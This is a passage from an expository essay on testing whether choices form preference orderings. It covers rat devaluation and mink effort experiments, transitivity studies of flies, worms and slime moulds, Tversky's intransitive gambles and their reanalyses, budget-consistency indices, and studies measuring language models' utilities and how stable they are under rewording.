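Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated strictly within each session. Adams and Dickinson then made one group averse to the food they had worked for, and a control group averse to the free food, by pairing the relevant food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

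Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. The rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. They could not have learned during the test that pressing produced food they now disliked, because it produced no food. The illness alone doesn't explain the difference, since the control group had been ill too, and later tests showed that its aversion was about as strong. The rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately: that pressing the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad.

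This is also evidence that the rats' values work together with something like beliefs. In a version by Robert Rescorla, rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. After he paired one of these rewards with illness, the rats less often performed the action that had produced that reward. An alphabet rule would produce the same choices as before, because the names of the lever and the chain hadn't changed.

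Devaluing a reward can reduce one of the actions that lead to it but not another, which a simple account of preferences wouldn't predict. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a drink. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session with sugar water as the reward, eight of the rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately and the other eight six hours later, too late to associate the injection with the sugar. The next day, with no reward on offer, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

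In a second experiment, all of the rats had the injection immediately, and some could taste the sugar water again before the test. The rats that could taste it again also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to experience how bad the sugar now tastes before this affects actions further from the reward. So a rat can be averse to the sugar for a while and still perform the first action needed to get it. The researchers attribute the drop in the second action to a different process, in which cues close to the reward affect behaviour more directly.

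With enough practice, rats may stop responding to the change at all. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that keep pressing a lever for a pellet they would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call this a habit. In one experiment at his laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was playing. If every tone brought a pellet, they formed a habit, but if only half of the tones did, they still pressed less once they had become averse to the pellets. Both groups had the same number of rewarded presses, so the amount of practice alone is a poor guide to whether a rat has formed a habit. In an earlier experiment with tones, pressing still depended on the pellet's value after about 1,054 rewards, although rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360.

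Researchers still use this test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice worked for one flavour of a liquid food. They then had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another one before the lever test. After limited training, they pressed the lever less if they had just had the flavour they had worked for.

A person who takes figs over grapes every day may be like either group of rats in Bouton's laboratory. Her choices would look the same until figs stopped being worth taking. Guala counted Tony's habit of refusing pepperoni pizza as the same preference Tony had when he first refused it. This seems reasonable as long as Tony would change the habit if he no longer had his reason for it. It is harder to say that a rat prefers to have a pellet that it works for and then refuses.

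### Paying a cost

People often go to some trouble to get what they prefer, and find another way when the usual one fails. If the canteen moves its figs to a distant counter, a customer who reaches for whatever is nearest will stop taking them, while one who prefers figs may walk over. An observer can use the length of the walk to gauge how strong the preference is.

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) measured how hard captive mink would push to reach different things. The same researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the set-up in detail. Eight male and eight female mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven other compartments. Six held a pool of water, a raised platform, an extra nest, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and new objects such as traffic cones, which were changed every day. The seventh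 was empty, to measure how hard the mink would push just for more space. The researchers increased the weight on the doors in steps from nothing to 1.25 kg, keeping each weight for a week.

They calculated four measures of value from the mink's visits:

- the total effort that the mink spent on a compartment
- the greatest weight that they would push to reach it
- the "consumer surplus", an economist's estimate of how much more something is worth than its price
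- how quickly visits fell as the door got heavier

The pool ranked first on all four measures. The ranking on any one measure can't show whether the choices were transitive, because each compartment gets a single number, and numbers can't form a cycle. The agreement between the measures is more informative, though all four come from the same record of visits.

Mason and colleagues also shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in their urine. It rose by 33.8% when the mink couldn't reach the pool and by 50.0% when they had no food, but it didn't rise when they couldn't reach the extra nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript describes the two increases as statistically indistinguishable, but the test result it gives (t = 2.47) would normally count as a significant difference for 14 animals, so either the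 description or the test result is probably a mistake. The mink that became more active without the pool also had larger increases in cortisol, so some of the rise may reflect exercise instead of frustration.

The mink pass a test that the balance fails, because they used an unfamiliar action to reach something and kept using it as it became harder. Wild mink do not push weighted doors to get to water, and breeders had kept these animals' ancestors in captivity for more than 70 generations.

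Accepting effort or risk to get something isn't enough by itself, however. A ball rolling down a steep slope will push open a heavier gate than one rolling down a gentle slope. Organisms without brains also trade one thing against another. According to *Decision Making in Plants*, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism, weighs food against exposure to danger. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025) reports that effort affects which foods a tiny worm chooses, in a way that resembles how larger animals discount rewards that are hard to get. Accepting effort or risk is better evidence of preferences when the agent also responds to changes in the outcome, as rats do before they form a habit.

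### Flies, worms and slime moulds

Biologists have often found transitivity when they tested for it in some very simple animals. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, put male fruit flies with two females from different inbred lines and recorded which one each male mated with. They used ten lines, which make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The females within a line were genetically identical, so the researchers could repeat the same choice with different males.

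The choices were transitive in 95% of the sets of three, compared with the 75% expected from coin flips. A repeat of the experiment gave the same figure, and males of another strain reached 99%. The result hardly depended on which senses the males could use. The figure was 100% for blind males and for males in the dark, and 97% for males that could not detect certain chemicals on the females. When these last males were also in the dark, they mated too rarely to measure their choices.

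Arbuthnott and colleagues call this an unambiguous demonstration of transitivity, the hallmark of rational behaviour. But each male chose only once, and a single choice can't be intransitive, so the ordering describes the choices of the group. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that the close agreement between unrelated strains reflects the rankings of individual males. It may, but the females had a large part in the result too. Female lines that mated sooner after courtship began were "chosen" more often by males (a correlation of 0.81).

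If males courted every female equally, and females from three lines accepted after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, a male would always mate with the faster of two females. The choices would form a perfect ordering even though no male preferred one female to another. They would rank the females by speed of acceptance, much as a balance ranks objects by weight.

Two further results suggest that the males do contribute something. When the researchers corrected for the females' receptiveness, 88% of the sets of three were still transitive. They also gave males a choice between two decapitated females, which can't respond to courtship, and measured how long the males spent near each. In four of the five pairs they tested, males spent longer near the female from the line that was more popular in the main experiment, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

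The evidence that the choices benefit males is weaker. A line's popularity correlated with its number of offspring only when the researchers excluded one productive but unpopular line. After the correction for receptiveness, there was almost no correlation (0.004).

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. In *Caenorhabditis elegans Genomic Response to Soil Bacteria*, researchers offered worms every pair of four kinds of bacteria to eat and found a clear ranking: *Pseudomonas*, *E. coli*, *B. megaterium*, *M. luteus*. If a coin toss decided each of the six pairs, the results would form a consistent ranking 37.5% of the time. But this ranking matched how well the worms did on each food, and coin tosses would produce that match only once in 64 attempts. A ranking that an observer can predict in advance is much better evidence against chance than one found afterwards.

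Transitive choices still don't show that a worm compares the foods. Earlier work found that worms leave bacteria that are hard to eat and look for better ones. A worm that simply leaves poor food sooner than good food will usually end up on the better of two patches, even if it never compares them. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) are careful about this, and their title describes the worm as choosing between foods "as if maximizing economic utility". Inconsistent choices can have an equally simple cause. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* traces such choices to the way individual sensory cells work.

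Slime moulds reliably take the better of two options that differ in one respect, such as calories, temperature or light. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* notes that most of these choices need only a taxis, an automatic movement towards or away from something. In the one exception it gives, a slime mould connected two pieces of food by the shorter of two routes in arenas of different sizes, so the mould seems to respond to the ratio of the routes' lengths.

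These studies are better evidence that transitivity is a poor sign of preference than that worms have preferences. Choices are transitive whenever a single quantity settles each one, whether that quantity is sugar concentration, how soon a worm leaves its food or the weight of an object on a pan. Flies and worms may still have preferences. To find out, researchers would have to make a favourite food worse and see whether the animal stopped working for it before trying it again in the usual place.

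Consistency over larger sets of options is no better as a sign of preferences. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that a slime mould's preference between two foods can change when a third is added. *Decision-making without a brain* lists humans, starlings, honeybees and grey jays as making the same kind of mistake. House-hunting colonies of *Temnothorax* ants avoid it in some situations, so if consistency were the test for having preferences, an ant colony would sometimes do better on it than a person.

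## Testing for an ordering when choices vary

Most people and animals don't choose the same way every time. If the canteen customer takes figs over grapes on 14 days out of 20, an observer could call figs her preference because she takes them more often. Or he could ask whether she followed some ordering on each of the 20 days, perhaps not always the same one. These approaches lead to different tests, and the same set of choices can pass one and fail the other.

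### Transitivity for probabilities

Write P(F over G) for the probability that an agent takes F when offered F or G. She has to take one of them, so P(G over F) = 1 − P(F over G). Now suppose that P(F over G) and P(G over H) are both at least 1/2. Stochastic transitivity comes in three strengths:

- **Weak:** P(F over H) ≥ 1/2.
- **Moderate:** P(F over H) ≥ the smaller of P(F over G) and P(G over H).
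- **Strong:** P(F over H) ≥ the larger of P(F over G) and P(G over H).

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an agent who takes F over G 95% of the time, G over H 95% of the time, and F over H only 51% of the time. She satisfies the weak condition but not the moderate or strong one, because both require her to take F over H at least 95% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity often fails for an understandable reason. In an example that goes back to Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would always choose it over the plain bicycle, so the strong condition implies that the child would also always choose it over the pony. But the child still hesitates between the bicycle with the bell and the pony, like the graduate who preferred the better-paid teaching job to the ordinary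 one and could rank neither against nursing.

Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. In one study that He and Natenzon describe, the frogs chose male B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. The 69% satisfies the moderate condition, which requires 63%, but not the strong one, which requires 84%. A violation of the strong condition may therefore show only that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

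### Errors or several orderings

An agent's choices may vary because she makes mistakes, even though she has one ordering. She might misread an option, forget it or press the wrong button. As long as she errs less than half the time on every pair, she will usually take the option she ranks higher, so her choices will satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Her choices may also vary because her ordering does. In a random utility model, every choice follows a transitive ordering, but the ordering can differ from one occasion to the next. Suppose that an agent follows each of three orderings a third of the time:

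| Ordering | F or G | G or H | F or H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-G-H | F | G | F |
| G-H-F | G | G | H |
| H-F-G | F | H | H |
| Usual winner | F, 2/3 of the time | G, 2/3 of the time | H, 2/3 of the time |

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just been teaching. She teaches in three different buildings, so she usually chooses place F over G, G over H, and H over F. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, because P(F over H) is only 1/3, yet she never has a cyclical ranking. The arithmetic is the same as for Guala's hiring committee, with three occasions instead of three voters.

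Random utility models do rule out some patterns. Whenever an agent's ordering puts F above G and G above H, it also puts F above H. The first two rankings must coincide at least P(F over G) + P(G over H) − 1 of the time, because two events with probabilities of 0.9, for example, must overlap at least 0.8 of the time. So P(F over H) can't be lower than that, which gives the triangle condition:

P(F over G) + P(G over H) − P(F over H) ≤ 1.

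The agent with three orderings just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The condition must hold for every labelling of the options, but with three options the only other case to check is the reverse order, which here gives 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. With up to five options and no ties, an agent's choice probabilities can come from a mixture of orderings if and only if they meet all the triangle conditions. Larger sets need further conditions.

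| Choices | F over G | G over H | F over H | Weak | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three orderings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Passes (1.00) |
| He and Natenzon's example | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.51 | Passes | Fails (1.39) |
| Female frogs (F = B, G = A, H = C) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | Passes | Passes (0.78) |
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes | Passes (0.50) |

The triangle condition is slightly stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, even though it lets the ordering change. If we picked the three probabilities at random, they would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity three times in four and the triangle condition two times in three.

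An agent with a single ordering can also fail the triangle condition if she makes errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who ranks F above G above H and errs 5% of the time on F against G and on G against H, but 25% of the time on F against H. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. So an observer needs some idea of why the choices vary before interpreting a failed test. A pass doesn't show a steady ranking either, as we saw with the patients with frontal damage, and even choices made by coin toss satisfy the strong condition.

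### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Tversky set out to discover whether he could get people to choose in reliable cycles. He wasn't trying to estimate how common cycles are. He used five gambles, each of which paid a sum of money or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
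| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. But he expected the same people to notice the difference in chance between a and e and take the better chance.

In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard students chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. To qualify for the main experiment, a student had to favour the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and favour e over a. Eight students qualified. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would qualify about 16% of the time, so we would expect about three of 18 to qualify by luck.

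The eight students then came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they chose a gamble from each of the ten pairs four times, which made 20 choices per pair in all. Other gambles were mixed in so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of the gambles they had chosen.

One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose a over e in only 15%. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his test the violations were statistically significant for five.

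Tversky explained these choices by a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the options on one feature and decides by it if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise, she decides by another feature. Mr. S., who put rank before salary unless the difference in salary was large, followed a rule of this kind. The student just described usually followed one too in each of the ten pairs, taking the larger prize when the chances differed by 1/24 or 2/24 and the better chance when they differed by 3/24 or 4/24. Another student said in an interview that he had chosen this way. When Tversky asked him whether it might lead to intransitivities, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

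A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Of 36 students, 15 qualified by choosing on ability when it differed a lot and on the other scores when it differed little. Tversky then gave these students new groups of applicants, with scores spaced to suit the threshold each student seemed to use. The students' choices formed cycles in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. His rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%.

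He tested the students on new choices after selecting them, so the selection that critics often complain about isn't a problem for the question he asked. But we can't generalize from the six out of eight to other people, because he selected the students and designed the gambles to produce cycles. When he gave the qualifying test to another 36 students, 13 passed with the original gambles, but only six passed when he doubled the differences in chance.

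### Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis

Tversky had also used the wrong statistical table. The usual one doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the data fall just outside them. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with the right distribution, and only one student's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of the original paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

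Regenwetter and colleagues added that even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity wouldn't show that anyone's preferences were cyclical, because the agent with three orderings violates it too. They therefore tested the students' choices against all 20 triangle conditions that apply to five gambles. The student who took a over e only 15% of the time violated six of them. For example, he took a over c in 70% of trials and c over e in 60%, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. But with 20 choices per pair, departures as large as his would occur by chance about a third of the time even if his true probabilities met every condition. Only one of the eight students departed significantly from the conditions.

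They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles: the original five with prizes adjusted for inflation, five with equal average payoffs, and five with prizes such as film rentals or sandwiches. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices departed significantly from the triangle conditions. We would expect two or three by chance at the usual 5% level, but both came from the same student, which would be unlikely if chance were the only cause.

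They also reanalysed published data. In 107 sets of choices pooled across people, only four departed significantly from the conditions. By contrast, four of the 12 grey jays in a study by Thomas Waite departed significantly, and the probability of four or more doing so by chance is only about 1 in 450. The test assumes that choosers are never indifferent, so these birds may not have had cyclical preferences, but they are still a better candidate for them than the Harvard students.

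A Bayesian reanalysis by Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusions over the alternatives they considered. Those alternatives didn't include random utility models, so the analysis doesn't settle whether the students' orderings were changing.

### Birnbaum's objections

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that there is little evidence for the cycles reported in 1969, but argues that the triangle condition can't show that people lack such cycles. To adapt one of his examples, suppose that two-thirds of the time an agent ranks F over G, G over H, and H over F, and the rest of the time she ranks each pair the other way. Her preferences are always cyclical, but she passes the triangle condition because she chooses F over G, G over H, and H over F two-thirds of the time each, just like the agent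 with three orderings.

To tell these agents apart, we have to look at which combinations of choices each one makes. Suppose we offer each agent all three pairs within a few minutes, and repeat this many times. If the agent with three orderings keeps the same one for those few minutes, it will never choose in a cycle, while the agent with cyclical preferences always will. Nobody can check this for the 1969 experiment, because only the percentages for each pair survive.

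The comparison also depends on how long the agent keeps an ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that choices are independent, as if the agent drew a new ordering for each one. Under that assumption, even the agent with three orderings would choose in a cycle a third of the time. She would choose F over G, G over H, and H over F with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27.

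Birnbaum doubts this assumption. For 15 of the 18 students in the repeated experiment, choices made close together were more alike than choices made further apart, which suggests that their rankings drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answer later tests of his by arguing that the false-alarm rate of those tests is unknown, and that the students' choices pass a test whose error rate is known. This defends the statistics, but it would be surprising if people's preferences were independent from one minute to the next, because someone who wants a large prize now will usually still want one three questions later.

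In his own model, a person's true preferences, which may or may not be transitive, stay fixed within a short block of trials, but she makes random errors. To estimate the errors, he asks the same question twice in each block. If she errs with probability *e* on a question, her two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). So if they differ 18% of the time, *e* is 10%. A person who ranks F above G above H and errs 10% of the time on each pair would choose in a cycle (F over G, G over H, H over F) in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of blocks, and in the reverse cycle in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Only cycles beyond this 9% would be evidence of cyclical preferences.

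Allowing for errors also avoids a problem with random utility models. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of $95 or $12, and another an even chance of $84 or $10. Nobody has a reason to prefer the second, but a few people choose it anyway. In a model without errors, each of these slips counts as a real preference for less money, just as it did for the charitable interpreter when Cyril misheard a question.

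### How common true cycles are

Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez used this method to study 327 people who chose between versions of the 1969 gambles with prizes a hundred times as large. Birnbaum reports that in the set of three gambles they analysed, only about 1% of people seemed to have truly cyclical preferences. Among the 183 people who changed at most one of their ten answers when asked again, 141 had the same transitive ranking and 17 had the reverse.

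*Risky decision making* tested a different way of producing cycles. Consider three gambles:

- A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%.
- B pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 with 10%.
- C pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%.

A is at least as good as B in every way, and B is at least as good as C. Many students still chose C over A, perhaps because C has two large prizes. If they saw the advantage in the simpler comparisons, A with B and B with C, but missed it when comparing A with C, their choices would form a cycle. After allowing for errors, the researchers found very few people, if any, with truly cyclical preferences. People also chose C over A less often as the experiment went on.

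Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reach a different conclusion by measuring how long people take to choose. When two options are close in value, people take longer and make more errors, so errors tend to be slow. For each pair, the researchers check whether the agent chose F within one second more often than G, and repeat the comparison for every other time limit. If she chose F more often at every limit, they conclude that she prefers F, whatever pattern her errors follow. If she chose F more often at some limits and G more often at others, they draw no conclusion.

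They applied this to two older experiments on gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. One person in the scanner experiment chose as follows:

| Choice | Share of trials |
| --- | --- |
| A 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| A 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
| A 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

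The response times confirmed all three preferences, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a true cycle. It runs in the opposite direction to the 1969 cycles, because this person took the better chance when the differences were small and the larger prize when the differences were larger. Another person's choices also formed a cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times left one of the three preferences in doubt.

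The method could determine every preference in about 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the scanner experiment. On average, 19% and 14% of these, respectively, were true cycles. The share varied widely between people, ranging from none to half in the scanner experiment.

This is the best recent evidence that some people have cyclical preferences, but it depends on people choosing faster when their preferences are stronger. The agent with three orderings takes G over F only when G is at the top of her ordering and F is at the bottom, so she should choose quickly. She takes F over G when they are next to each other, which should take her longer. G would therefore be ahead at short time limits, and the method would rightly find no cycle. But if she took the same time over every choice, F would be ahead of G at every limit, G ahead of H, and H ahead of F, so the method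 would find a cycle in an agent who always has an ordering. Many experiments show that people are faster when their preferences are stronger, but the conclusion requires this to hold within each person's choices between rather similar gambles.

The estimates of 1% and 14–19% also measure different things. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated a share of people for one set of three gambles, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues calculated a share of possible cycles, including longer ones, in experiments designed to study intransitivity. A reasonable reading is that cyclical preferences exist but are uncommon, and that researchers find them mostly where a small loss on one feature brings a small gain on another. There is little reason to expect them between options that differ greatly in value.

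### Moral choices

Regenwetter and other colleagues have since applied these methods to moral preferences, which people may hold more firmly than preferences between gambles. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, they tested the choices of 28 people against three models. In the first, a person has a single ordering and makes errors less than half the time. The second is the same but allows far fewer errors, and the third is a random utility model.

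All 28 people's choices were consistent with the first and third models, but the model that allowed few errors did poorly. A statistical comparison favoured random utility. The researchers conclude that people's moral preferences are uncertain but transitive, and that policymakers need not assume that many people disregard moral principles.

This is good evidence that people's moral preferences don't typically run in cycles. It is weaker evidence that people have settled moral priorities, because the models that fit everyone would also fit someone who chose by tossing a coin. The failure of the stricter model suggests that many of these people didn't consistently apply one moral ranking, though they may have had firm views about some of the pairs.

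### Consistency in budgets

Economists often study purchases, where a shopper can buy any combination of goods that she can afford. She may never face the same budget twice, so economists can't estimate her choice probabilities by watching her repeat a choice. Instead, they measure how far her purchases are from fitting an ordering.

Suppose that the canteen sells figs and bunches of grapes, and that a customer spends £10 on each of two days:

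| Day | Price of a fig | Price of grapes | What she buys | Cost of the other day's purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 figs and 4 bunches of grapes | £5 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 figs | £8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's five figs and kept £5, and on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's fruit and kept £2. If she always likes to have more, each day's purchase implies that she prefers it to the other day's, so the two purchases together violate Samuelson's weak axiom. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function on which more is always better exactly when it contains no such cycle of any length.

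Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious a violation is. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence of a preference only if the alternative would have cost less than *e* times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest *e* at which no cycles remain. Here the alternatives cost 50% of her budget on Monday and 80% on Tuesday. At *e* = 0.8, Tuesday's purchase no longer counts, so the cycle disappears and her index is 0.8. Roughly, her purchases fit a preference ordering if we allow her to waste up to a fifth of her money.

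Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this index for 1,182 adults in a panel of Dutch households. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, at prices that changed every time, and had an equal chance of being paid from either account. The average index was 0.881, so the typical participant's choices fitted an ordering with an allowance of about 12% for waste. People whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences between households. This suggests that the index captures something about how well people make decisions outside the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that consistency made people richer.

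A high index doesn't show that someone chose well. A participant who put everything into the first account all 25 times would score a perfect 1. But whenever that account was the more expensive one, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by putting everything into the other.

The index also measures the size of the worst inconsistency, not the number of inconsistencies. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) instead calculated how much money a trader could extract from a shopper by exploiting the cycles in her choices. They found many violations in households' food purchases, but most were small.

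### Whether a threshold can be more than a convention

The economist Hal Varian suggested an efficiency index of 0.95 as a cut-off for consistency. This has no more justification than the 5% level customary in statistics, and the same score can mean very different things depending on the budgets. If a shopper had picked at random among all the ways to spend her £10 on Monday and Tuesday (including fractions of a fruit), she would have violated the weak axiom only one time in nine and scored a perfect 1 the other eight. If she had £30 on Tuesday, she couldn't have violated the axiom, because anything she could buy with the full £30 that day would have cost more than £10 on Monday.

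A better approach is to compare an agent's score with the scores of random choosers who face the same options, as we did earlier with the chances of a transitive pattern. This is less arbitrary, because a score that random choosers almost never reach is evidence against random choice wherever we set the threshold. But we still have to decide how much better than random an agent must do to count as having an ordering.

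The result of a statistical test also depends on the number of observations. With few, an agent who often violates a condition may still pass, as most of Tversky's students did when Regenwetter and colleagues tested them. With enough, an agent may fail because of violations too small to matter in practice. The significance level controls how often we wrongly reject a model, not how far an agent may depart from an ordering before we stop attributing one to it.

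An observer can justify a threshold by how she will use the ordering, without relying on convention. Suppose a forecaster wins £1 for each correct prediction of what an agent will take and loses £2 for each mistake. She breaks even if the agent's ordering predicts exactly two-thirds of the choices, so she should use it to place bets only if it predicts more than that. If a mistake cost her £9, she would need an ordering that was right more than 90% of the time for the same agent.

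## Whether language models' choices form an ordering

Language models make it easy to collect choices. A model can answer the same question any number of times without tiring, and it has no access to its earlier answers unless someone includes them in the question. Tversky's main experiment produced 1,600 choices from eight students, while a study of language models may use 400,000 from each model. Researchers still disagree about whether models' choices form an ordering, partly because they record and count the choices differently.

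### Recording a model's choices

A language model writes one token at a time, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1 the software draws according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token.

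An observer can ask a model to choose between two options by answering "A" or "B", repeat the question many times and count the answers. Or she can read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its answer. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.24, she divides each by their sum, 0.96, and gets 0.75 and 0.25.

Counts of a model's choices vary by chance. A model that was exactly indifferent would take the first option at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes this variation but hides how close the choice was, because a model that gives "A" a probability of 51% will then answer "A" every time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences among films, repeats some questions ten times at temperature 0. If the ten answers agree, the procedure is repeatable, but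 the model may still favour one film only slightly.

Reading the first token's probabilities avoids sampling error, but it assumes that this token expresses the choice the model would make in a full answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and cites evidence that models can reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first. The method also excludes models whose developers don't release the probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude, and models that reason before they answer.

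With many options, researchers usually ask about some of the pairs and fit a utility model to predict the rest. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, which have 124,750 possible pairs. The fitted utilities always form an ordering, even if the choices don't, so the evidence that the choices form one is how well the utilities predict them.

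### Utility Engineering

The claim that larger models have more coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times in each order at a temperature of 1, and averaged the answers over the two orders.

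They then fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and its utility on any occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69.

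These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and larger models also had fewer cycles. In random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin tosses. But a random set from this list will often contain outcomes that are easy to rank, such as a kayak and a global catastrophe, so a rate below 1% is weak evidence of consistency in close choices. The trend with size is stronger evidence, because the smaller models ranked the same outcomes and produced more cycles.

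Averaging over the two orders also matters. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by answering "A" in both orders. The example supports this, since the effect appears only where the two prizes are close in value. Mazeika and colleagues also find that averaging makes the utilities fit better, but this is weaker evidence, because averaging would cancel a bias towards "A" whether or not it expressed indifference.

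### Changes of wording

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the question changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated it into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options and placed it after long passages about software. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Other researchers have found models' answers much less stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) contrasts these checks with studies in which answers to questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the response format and the order of the questions. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes similar effects from wordings that mean the same thing, including in moral dilemmas. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Naama Rozen and colleagues found that how consistent a model's values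 appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

Both sets of findings can be true, because utilities can correlate highly even when many choices are reversed. If two sets of normally distributed utilities correlate at 0.95, they rank one pair in ten in opposite orders. Most of these pairs will have similar utilities, and cycles are also most likely among such pairs.

The studies also differ in what they vary. A typing error gives a model no reason to change its answer, but a new situation may give it one. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) finds that under pressure, models give more weight to security and to reaching goals, and less to pleasure and exploration, though these shifts are limited. A person might do the same without being inconsistent, just as Steve ranks restaurants by speed when he is short of time.

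### Capability and consistency

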